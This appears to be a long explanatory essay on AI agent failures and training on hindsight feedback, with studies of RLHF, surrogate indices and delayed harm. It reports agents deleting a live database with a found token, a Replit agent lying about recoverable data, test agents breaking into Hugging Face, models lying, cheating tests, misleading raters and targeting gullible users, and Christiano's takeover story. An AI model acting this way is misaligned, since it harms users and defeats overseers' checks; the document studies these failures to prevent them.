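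When an action can be neither undone nor delayed, requiring prior approval may still be practical if few enough actions need it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) pairs actions with others that compensate for them, and requires explicit authorization for any action without such a pair. Waghmare and Sufi used recorded runs of AI agents to test a guard based on their reversibility classes. The guard held back the harmful action in all 29 runs with an identifiable attack, while a simpler rule that only distinguishes reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added nine approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs.

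### A deleted database

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses depend on. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token (a password for programs) on the developer's computer and used it to send a delete command to Railway, which hosted the database.

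Railway already gave anyone who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect at once. The token also gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway offered tokens with narrower access. The deletion made the backups look unavailable too, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway at first seemed unable to recover anything. Railway had restored the data by 27 April, but it could not undo the weekend that PocketOS and its customers had spent without the live database.

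Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now also covered commands sent by programs. This change came about a week after the PocketOS deletion, the complaint about which had spread across the internet. An earlier complaint had drawn little attention. On 13 April, another customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong data with the same command, apparently without an AI agent. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and pointed to the documentation, and the thread later closed automatically, marked as solved.

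The new delay helps with this kind of harm because people notice within minutes when a live database is gone. It would do little to protect an old archive that nobody opens until the end of the tax year.

An agent may misjudge whether the damage it caused can be repaired. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted 1,206 records about executives and invented 4,000 fake users to cover up the loss. It told the owner that he couldn't recover the data, which was false. If he had believed it, he would have lost the data permanently.

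Skill at a task is also different from skill at recovering from mistakes, and *UndoBench* (2026) proposes measuring the two separately. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks when nothing goes wrong, and 30 of those 60 when the testers introduce a fault, so it recovers half the time. A plain success rate of 30% would understate its ability to recover, because that rate includes the 40 tasks the agent couldn't do anyway.

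### Eighteen days in July

Unlike PocketOS, Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, did not know at once whose agent was responsible. Agents that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July 2026. Hugging Face noticed first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring, and cut off their access on 13 July, after about two and a half days according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know who had run the agents or which model they used.

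OpenAI's technical report gives the rest of the timeline. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its research systems. On 20 July the two companies compared the credentials each had found and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked the evaluation that day, stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and shut down the last remaining version from the same model family on 29 July.

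Hugging Face took two and a half days to shut the agents out. It was another week before anyone knew whose they were, and the final shutdown came 18 days after the break-in. Hugging Face is far better equipped than most victims. It used AI agents to read the logs and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, which few households or small businesses could do.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to complain

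The formula assumes that some of the people harmed will report it and that somebody will be left to respond. In the worst case, neither is true. If an AI's action killed everyone, *s* would be zero and no number of harms would produce a report. People might also survive but lose the power to correct anything, for example because the AI controlled the systems they needed to shut it down. *R* would then never end. Even an alarm set to go off after a single report would be too late if the first harm was the catastrophe. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, such an action closes off every later choice, so later information would be useless.

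The usual reply, which has some merit, is that smaller failures will come first and serve as warnings. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's incident, AI developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed at other firms. The PocketOS deletion led Railway to protect all its customers.

The reply assumes, though, that the warnings lead to a correction before a large failure happens, which the formula can help check. Suppose that one in 1,000 failures of some kind is catastrophic, and that nobody can tell in advance which. If correction comes after 10 failures, the risk of a catastrophe by then is about 1%. If it takes 3,000 failures to produce enough reports, as in the household example, the risk is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. To keep the risk at 1% over all 10,000 failures, no more than about one in a million could be catastrophic.

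Somebody also has to recognise a warning and act on it. OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent with internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July another alert led OpenAI to take a compromised system offline and tighten its controls, but the evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

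To serve as warnings, the small failures must also have the same cause as the large one. A company that fixes every dead pendant learns about phone lines, but not about what its agent would do with control of the power grid. An agent that behaved well only while people could still correct it would give no such warnings.

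## Training AI systems on judgments made after the outcome

Restoring a phone line fixes one mistake, but the household company also wants its agent to make fewer mistakes. The usual method is to train the agent on people's judgments of its work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Most of these ratings are immediate feedback, like the clicks that helped make GPT‑4o too flattering. The alternative is hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing the results or a simulation of them.

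### Why early ratings mislead

Someone who rates advice as soon as she gets it has to guess how it will turn out, and her guess depends partly on what the adviser said. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace much of the trouble with RLHF to this dependence. A chatbot can earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by making the rater more hopeful about the outcome.

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can choose among three. The cheapest costs $1,010, and the chatbot's product data don't list its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings tells her that it has 8K, and she chooses it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommends a $1,438 set that does have 8K.

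Liang and colleagues define a person's utility as the sum of what she gets from each later moment, with later moments counting somewhat less:

*U* = Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, *a*ₜ is what she does, *r* is how good that is by her own preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Let *z* be her state of mind when the conversation ends, and let *EU*(*s*, *z*) be the utility she can expect if the world is really in state *s* and she acts on *z*. There are then two ways to value the conversation:

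foresight value = average of *EU*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from *b*(*s* | *z*)

hindsight value = average of *EU*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from *P*(*s* | *w*)

In the first, *b* is what she believes about the world after the conversation. In the second, *P* is a world model's estimate, where the world model is a separate predictor of what happens next, and *w* is the information it has. Both values depend on *z*, as they should, because her beliefs determine what she buys. But only the foresight value also uses her beliefs to determine how well the purchase turns out.

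Suppose that no television in the shop is known to have 8K. Buying one with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says that the cheapest television has 8K and she is 95% sure of it, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model gives a 30% chance that it has 8K, the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the chatbot answers honestly, she buys nothing and both values are 0. Immediate ratings therefore favor the chatbot's claim over the honest answer, and hindsight ratings reverse that order.

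### Simulating the outcome

Waiting for real customers to regret their purchases would be slow, and with riskier advice it would be unethical. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the outcome, using a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

In each round, a simulated customer with a fixed requirement questions the chatbot, then chooses one of three options or buys nothing. The world model produces the outcome, for example that the television has only 4K, and she sees it before she judges the service. In the experiments, she visited two shops with separate chatbots and said which had served her better.

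The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for each task and used them to update the chatbot in two ways. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), they first trained a reward model to predict the comparisons. They then had the chatbot write new answers and adjusted it towards those that the reward model scored highly. With direct preference optimization (DPO), they adjusted the chatbot directly from the comparisons, without a reward model.

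The world model will sometimes be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulation still helps. If the world model's prompt leaves out the conversation, nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change the world model's estimate. In the example, the world model might put the chance of 8K at 45% when it is really 30%. The false claim then scores −0.10, which is still worse than the score for honesty. Under immediate feedback, the customer's estimate is also wrong, and the chatbot gains by making it as wrong as possible.

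This argument has limits. If the world model's figure were 60%, the false claim would score 0.20 and training would reward it. The chatbot also can't persuade the world model, but it can learn which purchases the world model overrates. Suppose the household company's simulator omits the fact that some pendants need the old phone line. It will then count every contract that cuts off the line as a saving with no drawback, and training will favour such contracts even if the agent describes them honestly.

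Liang and colleagues also prove that if a rater sees only the first *n* periods of two outcomes, the difference she sees between them is off by at most γⁿ times the largest possible difference, where γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before. If each month counts 10% less than the one before, a year of hindsight leaves an error of at most 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of that largest difference, and two years at most 8%. This limit falls quickly largely because later months count for less. An uninsured flood in year five costs the household just as much as one in year one, but it counts for almost nothing in the discounted total.

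### Shopping, restaurants and online courses

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each case offered three options. Every option had a price and eight features, any of which could be missing from the product data. The chatbot could see all the data, while the customer could see at most the prices. Two small open models from Meta, Llama‑2‑7B and Llama‑3‑8B, served as the chatbot. The much larger Llama‑3.1‑70B played both the customer and the world model.

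True utility ran from −1 to 1. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,200 scored 0.8.

As RLHF training went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. These are the results for Llama‑2‑7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction converted to the same scale from −1 to 1:

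| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. They were still almost perfectly satisfied. Using the adviser's own small model to simulate outcomes lowered utility only slightly, which supports the claim about imperfect simulations. When Llama‑3‑8B gave advice on restaurants and courses, RLHF again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while RLHS raised utility.

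The hindsight in the table is partial: the customer learns only some of what happened. With full hindsight in the shopping task, satisfaction and utility aligned. Partial hindsight can leave out the comparison the customer was missing. In the study with real people described next, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, but non-buyers learned nothing. If a chatbot wrongly says that no television has 8K, a customer who leaves without buying never finds out and has no reason to lower her rating.

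For that study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and assigned 20 to each of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama‑3‑8B chatbot trained with RLHF and half used one trained with RLHS. Participants chose questions to ask, read answers the models had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service, learned the outcome, and rated the service again. Buyers could return the product.

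The first ratings were nearly equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for RLHF and 3.69 for RLHS, so they alone would have given a company no reason to prefer the better chatbot, RLHS. After people learned the outcome, the RLHF rating fell to 2.65, while the RLHS rating was 3.71. True utility averaged −0.16 with RLHF and 0.43 with RLHS, and the regret rate was 64% with RLHF and 23% with RLHS.

Although the researchers trained the models only on shopping, the training also changed their scores on general tests of truthfulness. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented content, Llama‑3‑8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after RLHF but was 58% after RLHS. On TrustLLM, the model's average score on tests of hallucination was 44% originally, 43% after RLHF and 50% after RLHS. RLHS also beat RLHF on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit false answers.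 The effect on sycophancy was slight. Hindsight training avoided the losses caused by RLHF, but its gains over the original model were uneven.

### What small models and simulated customers leave open

These tasks are simpler than most real situations in which people seek advice. The customer knows exactly what she needs, one missing feature decides whether the purchase fails, the outcome is clear at once, and it affects nobody else. She also has no private knowledge that the world model would need, such as a plan to move house. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture long, intricate causal chains.

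It is also uncertain how well simulated customers stand in for people. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations, and the AI's preference matched the majority's every time. This is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would match all ten about one time in nine.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that models playing students with a particular misconception dropped it when they received feedback and solved the problem from scratch, even if the feedback addressed a different misconception. Models that were better at solving problems were worse at staying in character. A model simulating a customer might likewise reject a false claim that a real customer would believe.

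A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how immediate feedback had changed these advisers. When the data did not list the feature a customer wanted, Llama‑3‑8B claimed that the cheapest product had it in 21% of cases before RLHF and 85% after. When the data showed that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 12% to 68%. The model's internal estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims, so RLHF had mainly made it less likely to report those estimates accurately.

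Commercial training seems to be less extreme, since companies don't train only on how pleased a customer is. Sharma and colleagues, who had found that Claude's users often gave a thumbs-up to conversations that might disempower them, also tested the kind of reward model that companies use in training, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each up to 32 times, and picked the answer that the preference model scored highest. Disempowering answers became neither much more nor much less common, whereas picking answers by raw thumbs-up ratings might have made them more common.

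### Waiting for the real outcome

Delayed ratings from real users would avoid a simulator's errors. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension to collect such ratings in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. It prompted users for a rating after a chatbot conversation on a topic such as shopping or travel. If a user later opened a closely related email, such as a booking confirmation, the extension showed the conversation again and requested a second rating.

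Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants gave both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating 40 times, lowering it in 32 of those cases. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and a colleague replied that it had been repealed.

The evidence for a general decline is weak. Only one of the five measures, trust, showed a statistically significant change (*p* = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance more than a fifth of the time. The repeated questions may also have made people more critical. One participant said the surveys had drawn attention to how readily the chatbot agreed with everything.

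At the study's rate, collecting 10,000 delayed ratings would take about 1,100 people two weeks. Each participant earned between $40 and $100, so the payments would total roughly $45,000 to $110,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. But 69% of the study's conversations were about homework, and the second rating usually came within a couple of days. Judging a two-year contract by its outcome would take at least two years, however much the company paid.

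By the time people can judge the outcome, the company may have replaced the model, in which case their rating will concern a version that no longer runs. If each round of training has to wait 60 days for results, only six rounds fit in a year. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to improve users' well-being, says that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and that these are hard to turn into the frequent signals that training needs.

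A late rating also covers many actions. Suppose the household agent takes 40 actions in a year and the customer gives a single rating at the end. If the actions contribute equally and independently, the rating's variance is 40 times that of one action's contribution. Estimating the effect of one action then takes about 40 times as many ratings as it would if customers could rate that action alone.

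Two methods from 2026 use hindsight to assign credit to individual actions. *RELACE* (2026) measures the probability the model assigns to each of its recorded actions in a finished task, first given only the information available at the time and then with the final result added. It uses the change in probability to estimate how much the action contributed. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescores each recorded action with its immediate consequence visible, such as a message that the agent has picked up an apple. Both methods need the consequence to appear in the record. If the record ends when the supplier confirms the contract, neither method will connect a pendant that later stops working to the contract switch that caused it.

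An agent can also learn from outcomes without retraining. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on weeks of replayed real events, so nobody has to wait for the outcomes. In one setup, a process adds a note to the agent's context after each simulated day, listing its past commitments, how they turned out and statistics such as its number of false alarms. In another, three agents run side by side and only the commitments of the best performer so far count. Replay can be used to check a forecast because the real outcome is already on record, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had signed a different contract.

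### Early measures in place of late ones

If the real outcome takes too long, the company can train on early signs that predict it. Economists often combine such signs into a surrogate index, a method that Athey and colleagues developed. Let *S* be the early measures, *X* what the company knew about the household beforehand, and *Y* the late outcome. Past records give

index = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*],

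the average late outcome for households with those early measures. The company then runs a short experiment and compares the average index under the old and new versions of the agent.

Suppose 60% of the households that had to phone their new supplier in the first month regretted the switch two years later, compared with 10% of the rest. With a new version of the agent, 8% of households phone instead of 12%. The predicted share that regrets switching falls from 0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 10% = 16% to 0.08 × 60% + 0.92 × 10% = 14%, and the company learns this in a month.

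*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions this requires. The experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment achieves. The relation between early and late outcomes must be the same in the experiment as in the past records. The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that once you know *S* and *X*, also knowing which version of the agent a household had doesn't help you predict *Y*. Roughly, the agent's whole effect on the late outcome has to show up in the early measures. If the new version gets fewer calls by choosing suppliers whose phone number is hard to find, surrogacy fails and the predicted improvement is false. Surrogacy also fails with a bad insurance exclusion, which leaves no early sign.

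*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden causes can also bias the index, even when a change affects the late outcome only through the early measures. For example, people with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, so past records exaggerate how much a change in this week's use will affect next year's. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, the early measures improve while the late outcome gets worse.

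The method often does well in practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 experiments at Netflix to compare an index based on 14 days of data with results measured at 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, though the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the later data showed were worth launching. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for targeting customers, which is closer to training an agent. Optimising directly for revenue in the first one to six months brought no detectable gain over existing practice. After the first month, however, the surrogate index's estimates of the effect on revenue were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month figures.

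*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities have learned about such measures. Most thought that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time, but they named content quality as an exception. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar material for some users, their activity was higher after a month and lower after two years. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first searched more to finish the same task, then came back less often. Flattery from a chatbot looks like another such case, since it pleases people at first and may put them off later.

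The platforms also chose which outcome to predict, typically how many people still use the service six months later. A chatbot that makes its users dependent on it would score well on an index built to predict that outcome. The household company would have to choose an outcome that the household cares about, then measure it properly for at least some homes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, because even a company that wants to use surrogates needs one to find out which surrogates work.

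### Predicting what people would object to

The simplest way to get a prediction is to ask the raters. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) asked people to rank pieces of advice twice, first by what the advice seeker would most want now and then by what would help them make progress. The second ranking is better for training, but it is still a guess, and persuasive advice can distort it too.

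In an essay reproduced as Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano proposed an AI that predicts what a person would tell it to do and usually acts on that prediction. For each decision, the system has a very small chance, say 0.001%, of consulting the person instead. An agent that makes a million decisions a day would consult someone about ten times. That person could spend hours on each case and answer long after the decision.

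The rare consultations must actually happen, because they give the predictor a definite event to predict and examples to learn from, and they keep the people in practice. Their timing must also be unpredictable to the system. Christiano concedes that, like any form of oversight, the arrangement fails if the system is inclined to exclude people and has the opportunity.

The company could use the same scheme to collect judgments made in hindsight. It could pick a few switches at random, ask those households a year later how things had turned out, and train a predictor on the answers. The agent would then avoid a switch if the predictor forecast that the household would object to it a year later.

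Christiano argues that, with a strong predictor, every failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake that the person consulted would have made too. With an efficient agent, mistakes that the person would also have made could be common. If a household never discovers that it could have saved another £150, the correct prediction is that it won't complain. The predictor therefore has to learn what people would object to if they knew. To teach it this, the company would have to find out what other offers were available in the few cases chosen, inspect each home and tell the household everything it found. The company could afford to do this for ten cases a day, but not for a million.

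Current models can predict some reactions well. *Augur* (2026) tested whether simulating people's responses to a product or policy change helps a model reach the right verdict on it. Over 50 cases, OpenAI's GPT‑5.2 was right 46% of the time when given only the decision's title, and the simulation added 20 percentage points. Anthropic's Opus was right 84% of the time with only the title and did slightly worse with the simulation. Across all the models, the benefit fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance, so a strong model may do as well by predicting the verdict directly.

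Even a strong model can't predict an objection that depends on something only the customer knows, but its predictions could help the agent choose which questions to ask before signing.

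## How an agent can come to favour delayed or unnoticed harm

A harm counts against the household company's agent only if somebody would eventually report it, whether the company trains the agent on real complaints or on predicted ones. The agent can therefore improve its record either by doing less harm or by shifting to harms that people notice late or never.

Let *F* be the penalty for a harm, *d* the probability that somebody finds the harm and traces it to the agent, *T* the number of days until then, and γ the factor by which training discounts each day of delay. At the moment of the decision, the penalty weighs

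*d* × γᵀ × *F*.

With *F* = 20, *d* = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty is 10 if the harm surfaces at once and about 0.26 if it surfaces after a year. Suppose a harmful contract earns the agent an immediate reward of 1 because the price looks low. Training then discourages the contract in the first case and encourages it in the second. It starts to encourage the contract once the delay exceeds about 229 days.

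| When the harm surfaces | Weight of a penalty of 20 | Penalty needed to cancel a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | 2 |
| After 30 days | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| After a year | 0.26 | 78 |
| After two years | 0.0065 | 3,070 |
| After training ends | 0 | No penalty is enough |

A discount of 1% a day is steep, and the company could choose not to discount at all. A penalty after a year would then weigh as much as an immediate one if *d* stayed the same. But *d* will probably fall, because customers forget what they agreed to and companies delete logs. If only 4% of year-old harms can still be traced to the agent, the penalty weighs 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, and the agent again does better by choosing the harmful contract. Changing the discount rate doesn't help when the penalty arrives after training has ended. If the company finishes training in June, a flood in December can affect the training of a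 successor, but not the agent that chose the insurance.

### Planning, training and repairs

A capable agent could come to favour delayed or unnoticed harm through planning. It would predict when the harm from each contract was likely to surface, then choose the contract whose harm would surface latest or was least likely to be discovered. To do this, the agent would need a good understanding of the customers and a goal that a clean record would help it achieve.

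Training can produce the same choices in an agent that never considers complaints. The agent tries many kinds of contract, and training strengthens whatever choices led to a good score. Cheap insurance with a bad exclusion gets a good score because nobody has read the exclusion. The agent doesn't need to distinguish contracts that customers liked from contracts whose faults they missed, since both earn the same score.

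Repairs can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose 4% of the agent's contracts have a fault that shows on the first bill, and another 4% have a fault that nobody notices. Engineers use the complaints to halve the visible faults five times in a row. Visible faults fall to 0.125% of contracts, so complaints fall by 97%, but the share of bad contracts falls only from 8% to about 4.1%. Nearly all the harm the agent still does is hidden, although its tendency to cause hidden harm has not increased.

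The company needs to know which of these has happened. If the agent is planning, its goals are wrong, and a better complaints process may mostly teach it what to conceal. If the cause is training or repairs, finding and correcting the hidden faults could be enough. The company could test for planning by telling the agent, for a random half of its decisions, that inspectors will check the contract within a week, and then checking those contracts. An agent that plans around discovery should choose better contracts in that half. The test isn't conclusive, because training can also teach an agent to take more care whenever somebody mentions inspectors.

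### Christiano's story

In 2021 Paul Christiano published a short story in which AI systems come to run factories, investments and weapons. People can no longer tell a good factory design from a bad one, so they judge the systems by their results. Early on, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist.

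People respond by waiting longer before they judge results and by monitoring more closely. If a client eventually discovers a fraud, training penalises the adviser heavily, and if somebody corrects an audit, training uses the corrected figures. People also add cameras, satellites and a second set of auditors to check the first. The visible frauds stop, and people are healthier and happier than before by every measure they have.

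But each machine, as Christiano later explained, is searching for a plan whose outcome people will "judge as good in hindsight". If clients review their accounts after a month, a fraud that lasts three months succeeds. A review after a year would catch that fraud but miss one that lasts two years. Each extension removes the frauds that collapse soonest, which are also the ones people could have learned from. Once people will punish a fraud however late they discover it, only a permanent deception succeeds. At the end of the story the machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, permanently replace the training data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

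A longer review also makes deception harder, and a machine that couldn't deceive people forever might do best by serving them honestly. The story therefore depends on the machines' skill growing faster than people's ability to check their work. One reader asked why a security AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano agreed that people would train some systems to explain such risks, and that this would work as long as people could understand the explanation. In the story, people can no longer understand it. The sceptical watchdogs always report a danger, other auditors always report that all is well, and people have grown numb to the warnings.

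Christiano did not present this story as his forecast. He wrote in 2021 that the alignment problem was somewhat harder in the story than he expected and the outcome worse, although society also handled AI more competently. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He expected people to have more time to solve the problem and to make much more progress. He thought one of the least realistic parts was that the machines keep wanting exactly what their training rewarded. Machines with other goals would probably turn on people sooner.

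A more basic objection is that most failures will be easy to notice. In a discussion of a similar scenario, a sceptic pointed out that people notice when a self-driving car goes to the wrong place or a website crashes, and that a bank robbed by an AI will call the police even if the AI's owner doesn't care where the money came from. The sceptic asked for an example of a task in which everyone would miss the harm for months. The scenario's author answered with examples of human employees, such as programmers who leave faults in their code and officials who seem loyal while they plot a coup.

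The sceptic replied that these two cases are very different. A model could easily learn to write web pages that break on large screens if none of its raters had one. Plotting a coup takes foresight, which the sceptic did not expect ordinary feedback to produce by accident.

The sceptic is right about crashes and robberies, and most of the complaints to the FTC were about similarly obvious failures. But ordinary tasks also lead to needless medical tests and missed savings, which patients and customers don't notice for years. The sceptic also concedes a good deal with the web page example, because a hindsight audit fails just as badly when nobody planned the harm. The Mythos 5 agent of July 2026 planned to time a comment from its second account so that it would seem independent. This shows that current models can plan to avoid discovery, but not that training on complaints taught this one to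 do so.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In 2024, three groups of researchers studied how ordinary feedback could teach a model to exploit what raters miss. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the theory for a rater who sees only part of what an AI did, such as a log file, and has to guess the rest. Standard RLHF treats the rater's guess as the truth. For any way of behaving, on average,

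apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate,

where the last two terms measure how far the rater's guesses are too high or too low.

Suppose one behaviour looks best to the rater, but another is actually best. The first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. It must therefore increase the overestimate, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or reduce the underestimate at the expense of true value, which they call overjustification, or do both. Their proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record for the rater to see.

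In their example of deceptive inflation, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 to the user, a failed one is worth −4, and half of installations succeed. If the errors are visible, the average rating is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.5. If the assistant hides them, the rater sees nothing after a failure. She might think there is a 10% chance that the installation failed and a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try, which is worth 0. She then gives a rating of −0.4, and the average rises to 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.3, although the software works no more often. Hiding the errors raises the average rating unless she is certain that seeing nothing means the installation failed.

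The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. The household agent would do something similar if it chose a contract with a £50 welcome gift, which every customer notices, over one that saves £120 in small amounts nobody sees.

A rater with all the information can still miss a fault if she lacks time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human raters and small models of about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their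 own test cases.

| Task | What RLHF rewarded | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Predicted judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

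The share of correct outputs barely changed. The models had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their programs had become harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple test cases, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's wrong program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its fault was easy to see.

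The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the main problem was what RLHF had rewarded. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may miss the problem, because they can be fooled in the same way.

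### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Some raters are easier to fool than others, and a model can learn to tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama‑3‑8B, a small model with ordinary safety training, talk to simulated users, then repeatedly retrained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

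In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, a lie that a real traveller might discover only at the airport. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% proper advice. It recognised the 2% from background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it also learned to target them when the hints were less obvious. The model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

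The researchers then tried to prevent the damage by having GPT‑4o‑mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about success, which was easy to recognise, and learned the subtler tactic of talking users out of the trip. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful therapy, but it improved the scores on the safety tests.

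These users were language models, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their ratings were unrealistic. The experiments also don't show long-range planning. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two. But an agent can single out the people whose feedback is least reliable without planning far ahead. A household agent that learned which customers never complain could save its worst contracts for them.

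### Errors that reviewers miss

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to find. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about AI agents that do research on AI safety. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers recognise, so the remaining errors concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Copies of one model also tend to share their mistakes, so ten papers that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

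Safety research can't count on later experiments to expose such errors, as most sciences can. If researchers wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI is safe, it may be released before anyone finds the mistake, and a hindsight audit would then begin after the catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues also report how models from earlier in 2026 handled impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT‑5.5 falsely said that it had finished the job in 29% of samples. The researchers concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Figures like these include only the errors that somebody caught, so they can't be used to determine how many others exist.

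### Training without later rewards

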